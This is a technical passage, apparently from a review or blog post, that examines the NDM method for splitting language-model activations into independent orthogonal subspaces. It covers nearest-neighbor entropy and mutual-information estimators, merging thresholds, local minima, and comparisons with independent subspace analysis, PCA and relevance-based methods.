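2. Whatever the density, the expected log probability of landing in this ball is ψ(1) − ψ(N), where ψ is the digamma function. For large N, this is about −0.58 − log N. The ball holds roughly 1/N of the probability.
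3. If the density is constant inside the ball, this probability is also c_d εᵈ μ(x). Setting the two equal gives an estimate of log μ(x).

Averaging over all the samples gives

H(X) ≈ (d/N) Σₙ log εₙ + constant

where the constant depends only on N and d. Adding up the subspaces, which have dimensions d₁ to d_S, gives

H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) ≈ Σₛ dₛ × (mean log distance in subspace s) + constant

We subtract the joint entropy to obtain the total correlation. The joint entropy is the same for every rotation R, so any rotation that reduces the weighted sum of mean log distances reduces the estimated total correlation by the same amount.

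### A Gaussian example

For example, suppose a plane has an independent Gaussian variable along each axis, with variances 9 and 1 (standard deviations 3 and 1), and each subspace is a line. For a pool of a given size, nearest-neighbor distances on a line are proportional to the standard deviation along that line, so we can compare standard deviations instead of distances.

If the subspaces lie along the axes, the standard deviations sum to 4. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, both coordinates have variance (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and standard deviation 2.24, so the sum rises to 4.47. The coordinates now have a correlation r of 0.8. The mutual information between two Gaussian variables is −½ log(1 − r²), which here equals 0.51 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

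| Rotation | Standard deviations | Sum | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 and 1.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 20° | 2.84 and 1.39 | 4.23 | 0.28 nats |
| 45° | 2.24 and 2.24 | 4.47 | 0.51 nats |

The sum and the mutual information rise together, so minimizing raw distance finds the independent axes. Between 0 and 45 degrees, the sum of the log standard deviations rises from log 3 to log 5, and this increase of 0.51 exactly equals the increase in mutual information.

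### Where the derivation falls short

NDM minimizes a different quantity from the one in the derivation. It adds up raw distances with equal weights, while the entropy estimate takes the logarithm of each distance and multiplies the average by the dimension of the subspace. These differences can change which partition scores best. Huang and Hahn's statement of the estimate omits the factor for dimension.

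The following calculation is not from their paper. Take four independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviations 3, 3, 1 and 1, and divide them into two planes. We can put the two wide coordinates together and the two narrow ones together, or pair each wide coordinate with a narrow one. All the coordinates are independent, so the total correlation is zero either way, and the sum of the entropies is also the same. Raw distances are not. When the pool is large, the typical nearest-neighbor distance in a plane is proportional to the square root of the product of the two standard deviations:

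- {3, 3} and {1, 1}: √9 + √1 = 4
- {3, 1} and {3, 1}: √3 + √3 ≈ 3.46

NDM would choose the second grouping only because it balances the scales of the two subspaces. The entropy estimate is the same for both groupings, since log 3 + log 1 = log √3 + log √3. Both planes have two dimensions, so the missing dimension factor has no effect, and NDM differs from the entropy estimate here only because it omits the logarithm.

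Raw distance can also rank a dependent split above an independent one. Suppose the two wide coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and so do the two narrow ones. Keeping the correlated pairs together makes the planes independent and gives a score of 3.72. Pairing each wide coordinate with a narrow one gives a lower score, 3.46, despite leaving a total correlation of 0.29 nats between the planes. The lowest score over all rotations of this distribution, 3.22, still belongs to an independent split.

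The preference also depends on the pool size. If each activation has only one candidate neighbor, the scores in the first example become 4 for the grouping {3, 3} and {1, 1} and about 4.25 for the mixed grouping, so the order reverses.

Scales differ in real models. In the NDM partition of GPT-2 Small after layer 9, one subspace of 32 dimensions has a total variance of about 4,800 and another has about 300, so typical distances in the first should be about four times as long. One remedy would be to rescale the activations beforehand so that every direction has the same variance, as signal-processing methods usually do. This would remove the preference in the example with four independent coordinates. But directions that are orthogonal after rescaling are generally not orthogonal in the residual stream. Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues also warn in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based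 on Mutual Information* that a search restricted to rotations of rescaled data can miss the least dependent components when no fully independent ones exist.

The factor for dimension matters once merging has made the subspaces unequal in size. If a rotation shortens every distance in a subspace by 1%, the entropy estimate falls by about 0.01 nats per dimension, or 1.28 nats for 128 dimensions and 0.32 for 32. If all coordinates have similar variances, raw distances in the 128-dimensional subspace are only about twice as long as in the 32-dimensional one. NDM would therefore give the improvement in the larger subspace about twice as much weight, rather than the four times as much that the entropy estimate would give it.

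### Neighbors that are not very near

Even with the logarithm and the dimension factor, the entropy estimate depends on the density being roughly constant between a point and its nearest neighbor. This is plausible on a line but much less so in 32 dimensions, the smallest subspace size that Huang and Hahn use for GPT-2 Small. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbor in d dimensions takes about 2ᵈ times as many samples, or over 4 billion times as many for d = 32. In a 32-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances, the nearest of 409,600 samples is still roughly half as far away as a randomly chosen one, and the density changes a lot over that distance.

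A related estimator of mutual information has the same weakness. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) reports that the estimator's bias shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/(d₁+d₂)) for n samples of two variables with dimensions d₁ and d₂. For two 32-dimensional subspaces, this expression is still about 0.8 at 409,600 samples. It gives the rate rather than the actual error, but it suggests that adding data reduces the bias very slowly. Real activations may be easier to handle if they lie close to a few lines or surfaces within each subspace.

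However, if the components in a plane lie exactly on three rays, they have no density in the plane, and their entropy there is minus infinity. The joint entropy is also minus infinity, so the difference between the two entropies is undefined, even though the groups are independent. The derivation therefore fails in the ideal case that motivates the method, so we have to rely on the geometric argument for that case.

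Exact duplicates have a similar effect. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses nearest-neighbor estimates, notes that a single distance of zero makes the entropy estimate infinitely negative. Language models can easily produce duplicates, since two texts that begin with the same token have identical activations at that position. Using raw distances avoids this problem because a duplicate adds zero to the loss.

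Huang and Hahn omit the logarithm because, they say, including it in the training objective did not help in preliminary experiments, and taking it did not help in the toy networks either. They give no scores for these trials. Near-duplicates might be part of the reason the logarithm did not help. Its gradient is inversely proportional to the distance, so a few very close pairs could dominate each update. Huang and Hahn do not say whether they tried the logarithm together with the dimension factor, as the derivation requires.

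They also checked directly whether the subspaces become less dependent. In all three models, the estimated mutual information between pairs of subspaces was much lower after training than between blocks of the same sizes in the original coordinates, though in Qwen2.5-1.5B many of those blocks were already close to independent. This comparison is better evidence for the method than the derivation, since it uses real activations. But it relies on a nearest-neighbor estimator in high dimensions, and it covers only pairs, so it could miss dependence that appears only among three or more subspaces.

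### Local minima

Even if the best R under the objective separates the variables, gradient descent may not find it. In the toy networks, where the true feature groups are known, Huang and Hahn found that R usually got stuck. Typically, one subspace still responded to two groups and the overall loss remained too high. More training steps and different Adam settings did not seem to help.

They therefore added a procedure that scrambles part of R. It first finds the subspace with the largest loss, which is the most likely to mix groups. It then picks a second subspace at random, with probability proportional to its loss times its mutual information with the first. Finally, it multiplies the rows of R for these two subspaces by a random orthogonal matrix. This mixes the two subspaces with each other, leaves the others unchanged and keeps R orthogonal. The procedure ran every 3,000 steps for the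 first 60,000 steps and reset Adam's stored averages each time.

In a network with four feature groups in 12 dimensions, one two-dimensional subspace initially responded to all four groups. After 3,000 steps it responded to two of them, and later to only one. The loss fell as the subspaces became purer:

| Toy network | Search number | Loss after 3,000 steps | Loss with pure subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
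| Two groups of 20 | 4 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| Two groups of 20 | 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 | 4 | 0.340 | 0.322 |
| Groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Purer subspaces lower the loss by less than 10% with a search number of 4, and by more than 60% with 1,024. This explains why Huang and Hahn trained with the smaller search number but used the larger one to decide which subspace to scramble. The procedure worked less well in larger toy networks, which had 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64 dimensions. Some subspaces still mixed groups after 60,000 steps, and the final partitions were close to the true ones but not exact.

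Huang and Hahn do not use this procedure for language models, because preliminary results showed no benefit. Their matrices for GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B therefore come from ordinary gradient descent starting at the identity matrix. That starting point is not neutral, because the coordinates of trained models are somewhat special. In a variant that repeatedly splits the space in two, Huang and Hahn found that initialization "matters a lot". For example, putting a smaller subspace before a larger one gave quite different results from the reverse order, although the two problems are equivalent. They do not report whether NDM finds the same subspaces from different starting matrices. Language models have no known feature groups to check against, so when a subspace seems to hold two kinds of information, it could be because the model stores them together or because the optimization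 of R got stuck at a poor solution.

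## Choosing how many subspaces there are and how large

Gradient descent can adjust R but not the dimension configuration, which consists of whole numbers, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it. Training a separate R for each of many configurations and comparing the losses wouldn't work either, because the neighbor-distance loss tends to favor smaller blocks even when they are dependent.

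For example, suppose 10,000 points are spread evenly over a disk of radius 1. The average distance to the nearest neighbor is about 0.009 in the plane but only 0.0001 along either axis, so splitting the plane into two one-dimensional subspaces makes the loss more than 40 times smaller. But the two coordinates have 0.14 nats of mutual information however the axes are rotated, because a point near the edge in one coordinate must be near the middle in the other.

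Total correlation has the opposite problem, because merging blocks never increases it. In *MIC*, a paper on clustering variables by mutual information, Kraskov and Grassberger (2008) use a "grouping" property: the total correlation of X, Y and Z equals the mutual information between X and Y, plus the mutual information between Z and the pair (X, Y). Merging X and Y therefore lowers the total correlation by exactly their mutual information, which is never negative. A single block containing the whole space always has a total correlation of zero, the lowest possible value. Huang and Hahn say it is unclear what objective would be appropriate for the configuration, and they instead use a merging rule with an adjustable threshold. Independent subspace analysis (ISA), the signal-processing task of separating mixed multidimensional sources, has the same difficulty when the dimensions of the sources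 are unknown.

### The merging rule

NDM starts with small blocks of equal size and joins those that remain dependent after training. The starting dimension, called the unit size, is 32 for GPT-2 Small, 64 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 72 for Gemma-2-2B. The first two models therefore start with 24 units each. The procedure is:

1. Train R without merging for 2.5 times the merging interval. Huang and Hahn tried intervals of 4,000 and 8,000 steps, so this delay is 10,000 or 20,000 steps.
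2. After that, at every multiple of the interval, estimate the mutual information between each pair of subspaces. With 24 units, there are 276 pairs.
3. Divide each estimate by the sum of the two subspaces' dimensions.
4. Sort the pairs above the merging threshold and merge them from the highest down, skipping any pair that includes a subspace already merged in this round. Merge at most S/8 pairs, where S is the current number of subspaces.
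5. Reset Adam's stored averages and continue training R.
6. Stop when no pair is above the threshold, or when training reaches the step limit.

Merging two blocks changes the loss, because NDM then computes nearest neighbors in their joint space. The numbers in R stay the same, although merging may reorder the rows.

Kraskov and Grassberger's clustering algorithm merges in a similar way. It joins the two closest variables, treats them as one, computes the new variable's mutual information with all the others, and repeats. It keeps the original variables fixed and continues until one cluster remains, which gives a complete tree that a user can cut at any level. NDM instead retrains R between merges and returns only the partition at which it stops.

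### What the threshold means

Huang and Hahn divide by dimension because they treat it as a very rough estimate of entropy, which limits how much information two subspaces can share. The result should roughly indicate what fraction of the entropy disappears when the other subspace is known. At 0.04, the threshold they selected for GPT-2 Small, the amount of information needed for a merge depends strongly on size:

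| Dimensions of the two subspaces | Information needed | Equivalent shared variable |
|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 2.56 nats | 13 equally likely values |
| 32 and 128 | 6.40 nats | About 600 equally likely values |
| 128 and 128 | 10.24 nats | About 28,000 equally likely values |

This makes sense if the dependence extends over all the dimensions. Suppose each coordinate of one Gaussian subspace has a correlation of 0.385 with its counterpart in another, and there are no other correlations. Each pair of coordinates then shares 0.08 nats, so two 32-dimensional subspaces share 2.56 nats and two 128-dimensional ones share 10.24, which puts both pairs of subspaces at the threshold.

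Dividing by dimension works less well when several subspaces share a single variable. Suppose three 32-dimensional subspaces all encode the same variable, which has 20 equally likely values, and are otherwise independent. Each pair shares 3.0 nats, or 0.047 per dimension, so NDM merges two of them. The merged subspace still shares only 3.0 nats with the third, or 0.031 per dimension, so the third stays separate unless further training of R moves the information.

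The rule also compares subspaces only in pairs. If three subspaces are related like the two coins and the variable that records whether they match, the mutual information between any two of them is zero, so NDM never merges them.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Huang and Hahn selected a threshold of 0.02. With units of 64 dimensions, the first merges again require 2.56 nats. For Gemma-2-2B, they selected 0.01, which corresponds to 1.44 nats for two units. Of the five thresholds they tried, 0.01 was the lowest, so a lower one might have worked better.

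### Recovering known groups in toy networks

Huang and Hahn tested the merging rule on four toy networks whose feature groups they knew. They used a slightly different version of NDM, with a unit size of 2 and a threshold of 0.04. They trained R for 60,000 steps before the first merge and then checked for merges every 3,000 steps.

The first network had two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions. NDM used a unit size of 2, so it started with six planes. After 60,000 steps, each plane responded to only one group, and merging then produced one six-dimensional subspace for each group. The groups occupied only five dimensions each, but NDM had to assign all 12 dimensions to subspaces, and each subspace had to have an even number of dimensions.

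The second network had groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, also in 12 dimensions. Before merging, the normalized mutual information was 0.55 between the first and fifth planes, 0.49 between the second and sixth, and below 0.03 for every other pair. NDM merged these two pairs and left the other two planes unmerged, which gave the correct number of subspaces and the correct dimensions.

| Group sizes | Starting planes | Final partition |
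|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 6 | Correct: two subspaces of 6 dimensions |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 6 | Correct: two of 4 dimensions and two of 2 |
| 80, 80 | 16 | Close to correct |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 32 | Close to correct |

Huang and Hahn attribute most of the errors in the two larger networks to planes that still mixed groups when merging began, and say that the information estimates usually worked well. A plane that mixes two groups shares information with the pure planes of both, so it can cause a wrong merge. Later training can move directions between subspaces, but it can't undo the merge, because NDM has no step that splits a subspace again.

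### How the information estimate works

NDM estimates mutual information with a method that Kraskov and colleagues built on the nearest-neighbor estimate of entropy. It is known as KSG, after its three authors. For each of N activations, it finds the k-th nearest neighbor in the joint space of two subspaces X and Y, where the distance between two activations is the larger of their distances in X and in Y. It then counts how many other activations are closer than this in X alone (n_X) and in Y alone (n_Y). The estimate is

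I(X; Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_X + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)]

If X and Y are strongly dependent, activations that are close in X are usually close in Y too, so the joint neighbor is near and both counts are small. With 10,000 activations and k = 1, counts of about 75 in each subspace give an estimate near zero, while counts of 7 give 4.6 nats. Huang and Hahn first divide each subspace's activations by the square root of their total variance, which reduces errors in practice without changing the true mutual information.

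The estimate is most reliable when the subspaces are independent. Kraskov and colleagues found that its average is then zero for every distribution and dimension they tested, although they did not prove that this always holds. A bias in the estimator is therefore unlikely to make NDM merge independent subspaces.

However, it could easily miss dependent ones. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) notes that in Kraskov and colleagues' comparisons, every substantial error was an underestimate, and overestimates were only a few percent. According to *Estimating Mutual Information via Geodesic kNN* (2021), the neighbor counts grow on average with the number of dimensions, and larger counts lower the estimate.

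Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* that KSG converges to the true value as the sample grows, but convergence can be extremely slow in high dimensions. With 409,600 activations, the previous section's expression for how the bias shrinks equals 0.04 for two planes and 0.95 for two 128-dimensional subspaces. Good performance on planes in toy networks is therefore little evidence of how well the method works on subspaces of the size used in language models. Kraskov and colleagues also give two variants of the estimator. NDM uses the first, but they recommend the second for very high dimensions, where the first can have severe systematic errors.

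Strong dependence also makes it less accurate to assume that density is roughly constant around each point. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) compares two boxes that each hold a point's nearest neighbors, one where the points are evenly spread and one where they are strongly correlated and fill only a narrow part of the box.

The formula also limits the estimate to at most ψ(N) − ψ(k), because neither count can be less than k − 1. For k = 1, this limit is about log N + 0.58. Two 128-dimensional subspaces need an estimate of 10.24 nats to merge at a threshold of 0.04, so with fewer than about 15,700 activations they could never merge, however dependent they were. Even with 409,600 activations, the estimate would reach 10.24 nats only if each count were typically about two or three. Huang and Hahn's paper does not give N or k for these estimates.

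The toy test shows how large the underestimate can be. If two pure planes hold the same feature group, both encode the strength of the active feature. Since this strength varies continuously and each plane determines it exactly, the true mutual information is infinite, but the normalized value of 0.55 corresponds to an estimate of only 2.2 nats. The underestimate did no harm in the toy test because all the unrelated pairs were below 0.12 nats, but it could matter in a language model where many pairs are near the threshold. NDM would then stop merging too early, especially among large subspaces.

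*Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) describes how to estimate KSG's bias and standard error directly from the data. It also warns that a large k can miss fine structure and give values that are too low. Huang and Hahn do not report estimates of bias or standard error, which could show whether sampling error affects their merges.

### The number of subspaces in GPT-2 Small

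With a search number of 409,600, Huang and Hahn obtained the following numbers of subspaces after layers 4, 6, 8 and 9 of GPT-2 Small:

| Merging threshold | Interval of 4,000 steps | Interval of 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| 0.03 | 7, 9, 8, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| 0.04 | 10, 10, 12, 13 | 11, 11, 12, 13 |
| 0.05 | 10, 13, 15, 16 | 12, 15, 14, 15 |

Across all 24 combinations of settings, the number of subspaces after layer 9 ranged from 5 to 19. Even the search number affected the count, although its purpose is to find closer neighbors when training R. With a threshold of 0.05 and the short interval, the smallest pool gave 14, 16, 17 and 19 subspaces, and the largest gave 10, 13, 15 and 16.

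The repeated nines probably reflect the limit of 100,000 steps. With an interval of 8,000 steps, the first merging round can happen at step 24,000 and the last at step 96,000, which allows ten rounds. If S/8 is rounded down, with a minimum of one merge per round, the fastest possible sequence is 24, 21, 19, 17, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9. This reaches nine subspaces in the tenth round, and no run with the long interval had fewer. The short interval allows 23 rounds, so those runs had time to reach five or six.

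This calculation also fits the runs that Huang and Hahn selected, which used a threshold of 0.04 and the long interval. At the fastest possible pace, NDM would reach 13 subspaces at step 64,000 and 11 at step 80,000, then stop at the next check. Training took roughly 80,000 steps, so the cap on merges per round may have limited how fast subspaces merged for most of these runs.

If the model naturally divided into a certain number of subspaces, we would expect a range of thresholds to give that number. In the second toy network, any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have selected the same two pairs for the first merges. GPT-2 Small showed no such range. In the short-interval runs with the largest pool, thresholds of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 gave 5, 8, 12 and 15 subspaces after layer 8. The number also rose with each increase in threshold for layers 6 and 9. For layer 4, it rose until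 0.04 and was the same at 0.05.

This suggests that the dependence between pairs of subspaces varies gradually, with no clear gap between related and unrelated pairs. Variables such as city, country and continent could produce this pattern. Huang and Hahn say that a city's country and continent have high mutual information, so NDM might merge them even if the model stored them separately. A low threshold would then give a few broad subspaces, and a high one would divide some of them. Both partitions could be useful, but Huang and Hahn do not report whether the subspaces found at a high threshold lie inside those found at a low one.

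Huang and Hahn used tests to choose among the settings. The two best settings were nearly tied, but one gave 11 to 13 subspaces and the other gave 12 to 15. The tests help exclude poor partitions, but they don't identify a single correct number of subspaces.

### The limit set by the unit size

NDM can't find a subspace smaller than one unit. In GPT-2 Small, a unit has 32 dimensions, so the size of every subspace is a multiple of 32 and there can be at most 24 subspaces. Huang and Hahn think the model very likely has variables with only a few possible values, such as sentiment, and stores them in tiny subspaces. A variable that needs two dimensions must share its unit with 30 other dimensions. If those dimensions hold unrelated information, merging units can't separate it from the variable.

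Smaller units would allow a finer partition, and their mutual information would be easier to estimate. But with eight-dimensional units, GPT-2 Small would start with 96 subspaces and 4,560 pairs. At a threshold of 0.04, the first merges would also need only 0.64 nats of mutual information, so units might merge because of dependence too weak to join two 32-dimensional units.

Huang and Hahn normally set the unit size to half the dimension of an attention head. They call unit size a key setting but did not test it extensively, because they lacked the compute to try so many combinations. They suggest that a large search number might help less when units are small, so some of that compute could go to additional steps. They also suggest merging until a chosen number of subspaces remains, which would replace the threshold with another setting to choose.

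### Splitting instead of merging

Huang and Hahn also tried starting with the whole space and repeatedly dividing it in two. For a space of 100 dimensions, for example, they would:

1. Train a separate orthogonal matrix for each of several divisions, such as [25, 75], [50, 50] and [75, 25].
2. Measure the normalized mutual information for each division and keep the one with the lowest value, provided it is below the threshold.
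3. Repeat the search inside each of the two subspaces. A subspace of 75 dimensions might become [18, 57], [36, 39] or [54, 21].
4. Stop when no subspace has a division below the threshold, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Each new rotation acts only inside the subspace being divided, so a child subspace always lies within its parent and the divisions form a tree. The first division might separate the current token from its position, and a later one might separate the token from knowledge the model has retrieved about it. The tree keeps both levels, whereas NDM's merging version returns only one.

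The method also allows sizes that are not multiples of a fixed unit. However, it trains several matrices for every division and keeps only one. Early mistakes are also hard to correct. If the first division splits a variable between the two sides, later divisions can't rejoin it.

In a preliminary experiment on the residual stream after layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn ran four rounds of splitting with three candidate divisions per round, a search number of 81,920 and 40,000 steps in total. This produced 12 subspaces of 12 to 162 dimensions. The merging version found 13 at the same site with the selected settings. The similar totals are weak evidence for a natural count of subspaces, because four rounds of splitting can produce at most 16.

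They then tested which subspaces hold the starting year in prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They replaced one subspace's component with its value from a prompt with a different year, and measured how much the total probability of valid answers fell:

| Version | Subspace with the largest effect | Drop in probability | Drop per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 162 dimensions | 40.7 percentage points | 0.25 points |
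| Merging | 64 dimensions | 29.7 percentage points | 0.46 points |

Splitting put more of the effect into one subspace, but that subspace was the largest of the 12. Merging produced a smaller subspace with a stronger effect per dimension. Huang and Hahn conclude that splitting did not give better results and took longer to train, though they think a better way to choose the dimensions could make it more efficient.

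## Other algorithms for an unlabeled orthogonal split

NDM is not the only way to find a partition from activations alone. In the 2000s, signal-processing researchers worked on nearly the same problem under the name independent subspace analysis (ISA). Other methods choose subspaces by their variance, by their effect on the output, or by how well one subspace predicts another. They also differ in how they set the dimensions:

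| Method | What it optimizes | How it sets the dimensions | Data in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent subspace analysis | Independence between subspaces, after rescaling the data | Given in advance, though grouping could also find them | Synthetic mixtures |
| Principal component analysis | Variance | No rule of its own | GPT-2 Small |
| Relevance-based subspaces | Contribution to a chosen output | Given in advance | Image classifiers |
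| Minimax training | Difficulty of predicting one subspace from another | Given in advance | Unspecified model |
| Prediction-anchored split | Variance, after removing the predicted token's direction | From how the variance is spread | 18 language models |

### Independent subspace analysis

Suppose several groups of people at a party are discussing unrelated topics, while microphones around the room record mixtures of all the voices. People in the same group respond to each other, but the groups are independent. ISA tries to recover each group's signal from the recordings alone. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, use this illustration. Without echoes, their model is

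x = As

Here x is the recording at one moment, s concatenates the values of M independent sources, and A is an unknown mixing matrix. Each source can have several dimensions. If every source has only one, the task is called independent component analysis (ICA).

In a language model, x would be an activation, and the sources would be variables such as the current token and its position. The columns of A that belong to one source span its subspace. These subspaces need not be orthogonal.

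Even with unlimited data, ISA can't recover everything about the sources:

- **Order.** Renumbering the sources and the columns of A gives the same recordings.
- **Coordinates within a source.** We can rotate or stretch a source and build the opposite change into A. Only the subspace as a whole is recoverable, as with NDM's blocks.
- **Gaussian parts.** Independent Gaussian variables with equal variances have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so the data can't show which axes are the original ones. Szabó and colleagues therefore assume that the sources are not Gaussian.

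The standard first step is whitening. It subtracts the mean, rotates the data to the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. We can assume the same of the sources, because A can absorb any rescaling of them. If A′ is the mixing matrix after whitening, then

I = cov(x′) = A′ cov(s) A′ᵀ = A′A′ᵀ

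so A′ is orthogonal. It remains only to find an orthogonal matrix W that minimizes H(y¹) + … + H(yᴹ), where y¹ to yᴹ are the blocks of Wx′.

This is the same sum of entropies that Huang and Hahn use to interpret NDM, except that they rotate the raw activations. Póczos and Lőrincz (2005) had already estimated the entropies in ISA from distances to the k nearest neighbors. Huang and Hahn cite the nearest-neighbor entropy estimate of Kozachenko and Leonenko, but no work on ISA or ICA.

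Whitening also drops directions with zero variance, which exist when the sources occupy fewer dimensions than the recordings. NDM has no such step, so it has to assign these unused dimensions to blocks too.

### What whitening changes

The main difference between ISA and NDM appears when a network stores independent variables along directions that are not orthogonal. Suppose a and b are independent, uniformly distributed and have variance 1, and their directions in a plane are 60 degrees apart:

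h = a(1, 0) + b(1/2, √3/2)

The variance of h is 1.5 along the direction halfway between the directions of a and b, and 0.5 at right angles to it. On these axes, a has direction (0.87, 0.50) and b has direction (0.87, −0.50). Whitening divides the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so a 45-degree rotation puts a on one axis and b on the other, which makes the total correlation zero.

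No rotation of the raw plane can do this, as in the earlier example of two coin tosses stored 53 degrees apart. The best rotation leaves a total correlation of 0.25 nats. One axis then holds only a, and the other holds a mixture of a and b.

The result is more misleading if a and b are Gaussian, because the raw plane then has a rotation with zero total correlation whose axes record a + b and a − b. NDM's loss also favors these axes, because their standard deviations have the smallest sum. After whitening, every rotation has zero total correlation, so ISA can't find a and b either, but it doesn't favor the wrong axes. Low dependence between subspaces therefore isn't enough to show that they match the model's variables.

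Whitening also has drawbacks. The subspaces are generally not orthogonal in the original space, so the squared lengths of their contributions no longer add up to the squared length of the activation. The contributions themselves still add up to the activation exactly, so we could replace a without changing b.

Whitening also magnifies directions with little variance, including any noise in them. Huang and Hahn found that after layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the 32 directions with the most variance had an average variance of about 330, while the 192 with the least averaged about 1.6. Whitening would stretch the 192 directions roughly 14 times as much as the 32. This helps if later layers use information in the low-variance directions, but otherwise it mainly makes the search harder.

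Finally, whitening makes the directions of two sources orthogonal only if the sources are uncorrelated. A city and its country are related, so their directions could still be non-orthogonal after whitening. ISA might then fail to separate them for the same reason as NDM.

### Finding single components first

Searching for whole subspaces may be unnecessary. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved in 2006 that, under a certain condition, we can solve ISA by running ordinary ICA and then grouping the resulting components. The condition applies to the coordinates u₁ to u_d of each source:

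H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

This must hold for all weights whose squares sum to 1. It means that a mixture of a source's own coordinates never has less entropy than their weighted average. The proof has four steps:

1. After whitening, any orthogonal W produces outputs that are weighted sums of source coordinates. The squared weights in each output sum to 1.
2. Contributions from different sources are independent. The entropy power inequality, which gives a lower bound on the entropy of a sum of independent variables, implies that each output has at least the weighted average of their entropies.
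3. The condition extends this bound to the individual coordinates within each source.
4. Across all outputs, the squared weights on any one source coordinate also sum to 1. The total entropy of the outputs is therefore at least the total entropy of the source coordinates.

The source coordinates thus minimize the sum of one-dimensional entropies, which is ICA's objective. The only remaining step is to group the components into subspaces.

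The condition holds for sources with independent coordinates, for sources whose distribution is the same in every direction, and for two-dimensional sources whose distribution is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation. Szabó and colleagues add some weakly dependent sources, but say it is still an open question which sources satisfy the theorem.

An exclusive feature group can fail the condition. In the game example, the plane for rock, paper and scissors contains three directions, each perpendicular to one hand sign. The component along such a direction is zero whenever that sign is active, which is a third of the time. With a little noise, its entropy is finite but very low. These directions are 60 degrees apart, so at most one can be a coordinate axis. The other two then have less entropy than the weighted average of the axes, which violates the condition.

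However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, minimizing the sum of one-dimensional entropies would keep the line for heads and tails separate from the plane, so ICA followed by grouping could still find the correct split.

The ICA step needs no dimension configuration, because it treats every component separately. The grouping step could then find the subspace sizes, for example with Kraskov and Grassberger's clustering algorithm. This would resemble NDM with a unit size of 1 and a fixed rotation.

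Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, used a simpler grouping step that takes the number of groups and their common size as given. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Whiten the data and run FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm.
2. Apply cos(z) and cos(2z) to every component z, and add up the squared covariances between components in different groups.
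3. Swap two components from different groups whenever this reduces the sum.
4. Stop when a full pass over all pairs brings no improvement.

The cosines detect dependence that remains after whitening has removed all ordinary correlation. For example, if one component is always zero when the other is large, their covariance can be zero while the covariance of their cosines is clearly negative.

In one test, Szabó and Lőrincz mixed 50 two-dimensional sources, each a random point inside the shape of an English or Greek letter. These sources fall outside the theorem's known conditions. With 30,000 samples, the average error was 0.58%, where 0% is perfect separation and 100% is the worst possible. In another test, they mixed three sources whose distributions were the same in every direction. The error rose from 1.40% when each source had 20 dimensions to 3.37% when each had 110 (330 dimensions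 in total).

The larger sources are similar in size to NDM's subspaces in GPT-2 Small, and 330 dimensions is almost half that model's width. But Szabó and Lőrincz used exactly independent sources of equal size and gave the algorithm the number of sources. They also used orthogonal mixing matrices, so they did not test whether whitening helps when the original directions are not at right angles.

Szabó and colleagues report that general ISA algorithms sometimes did worse than ICA followed by grouping in earlier computer studies. ICA with grouping would therefore be a natural baseline for NDM, but Huang and Hahn did not include it. Grouping might be the main difficulty, since GPT-2 Small would have 768 components and 294,528 pairs to compare.

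### Splitting by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) is much simpler. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so we can compute them without gradient descent or the risk of a poor local minimum.

PCA does not determine where to cut its list of directions into subspaces, because all its components are uncorrelated and their variances do not show which ones belong together. For their PCA baselines in GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used the subspace dimensions from NDM. One baseline assigned the highest-variance directions to the smallest subspaces, and the other assigned them to the largest.

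The variance was spread very unevenly across the subspaces. In the first version, one 32-dimensional subspace held about 78% of the total variance after layer 6, although it had only 4% of the dimensions. Variables with large variance would tend to end up together in such a subspace whether or not they are related, and a variable that varies a lot in some directions and little in others would be split among several subspaces.

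PCA also removes only linear correlation. In the example with uniform variables at 60 degrees, its axes record a + b and a − b and leave a total correlation of 0.31 nats, more than the 0.25 nats left by the best rotation. Even when variables are stored at right angles, PCA can separate them reliably only if their variances differ, and the two coin tosses in the first section had equal variances.

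### Splitting by relevance to the output

A direction can have large variance even if the network's output does not depend on it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for subspaces that contribute to a particular output, such as an image classifier's score for "basketball".

For each activation a, they compute a vector c that describes how the output responds to a. In the simplest case, c is the gradient of the output. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for a subspace, the relevance of that subspace is

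R = (Uᵀa)·(Uᵀc)

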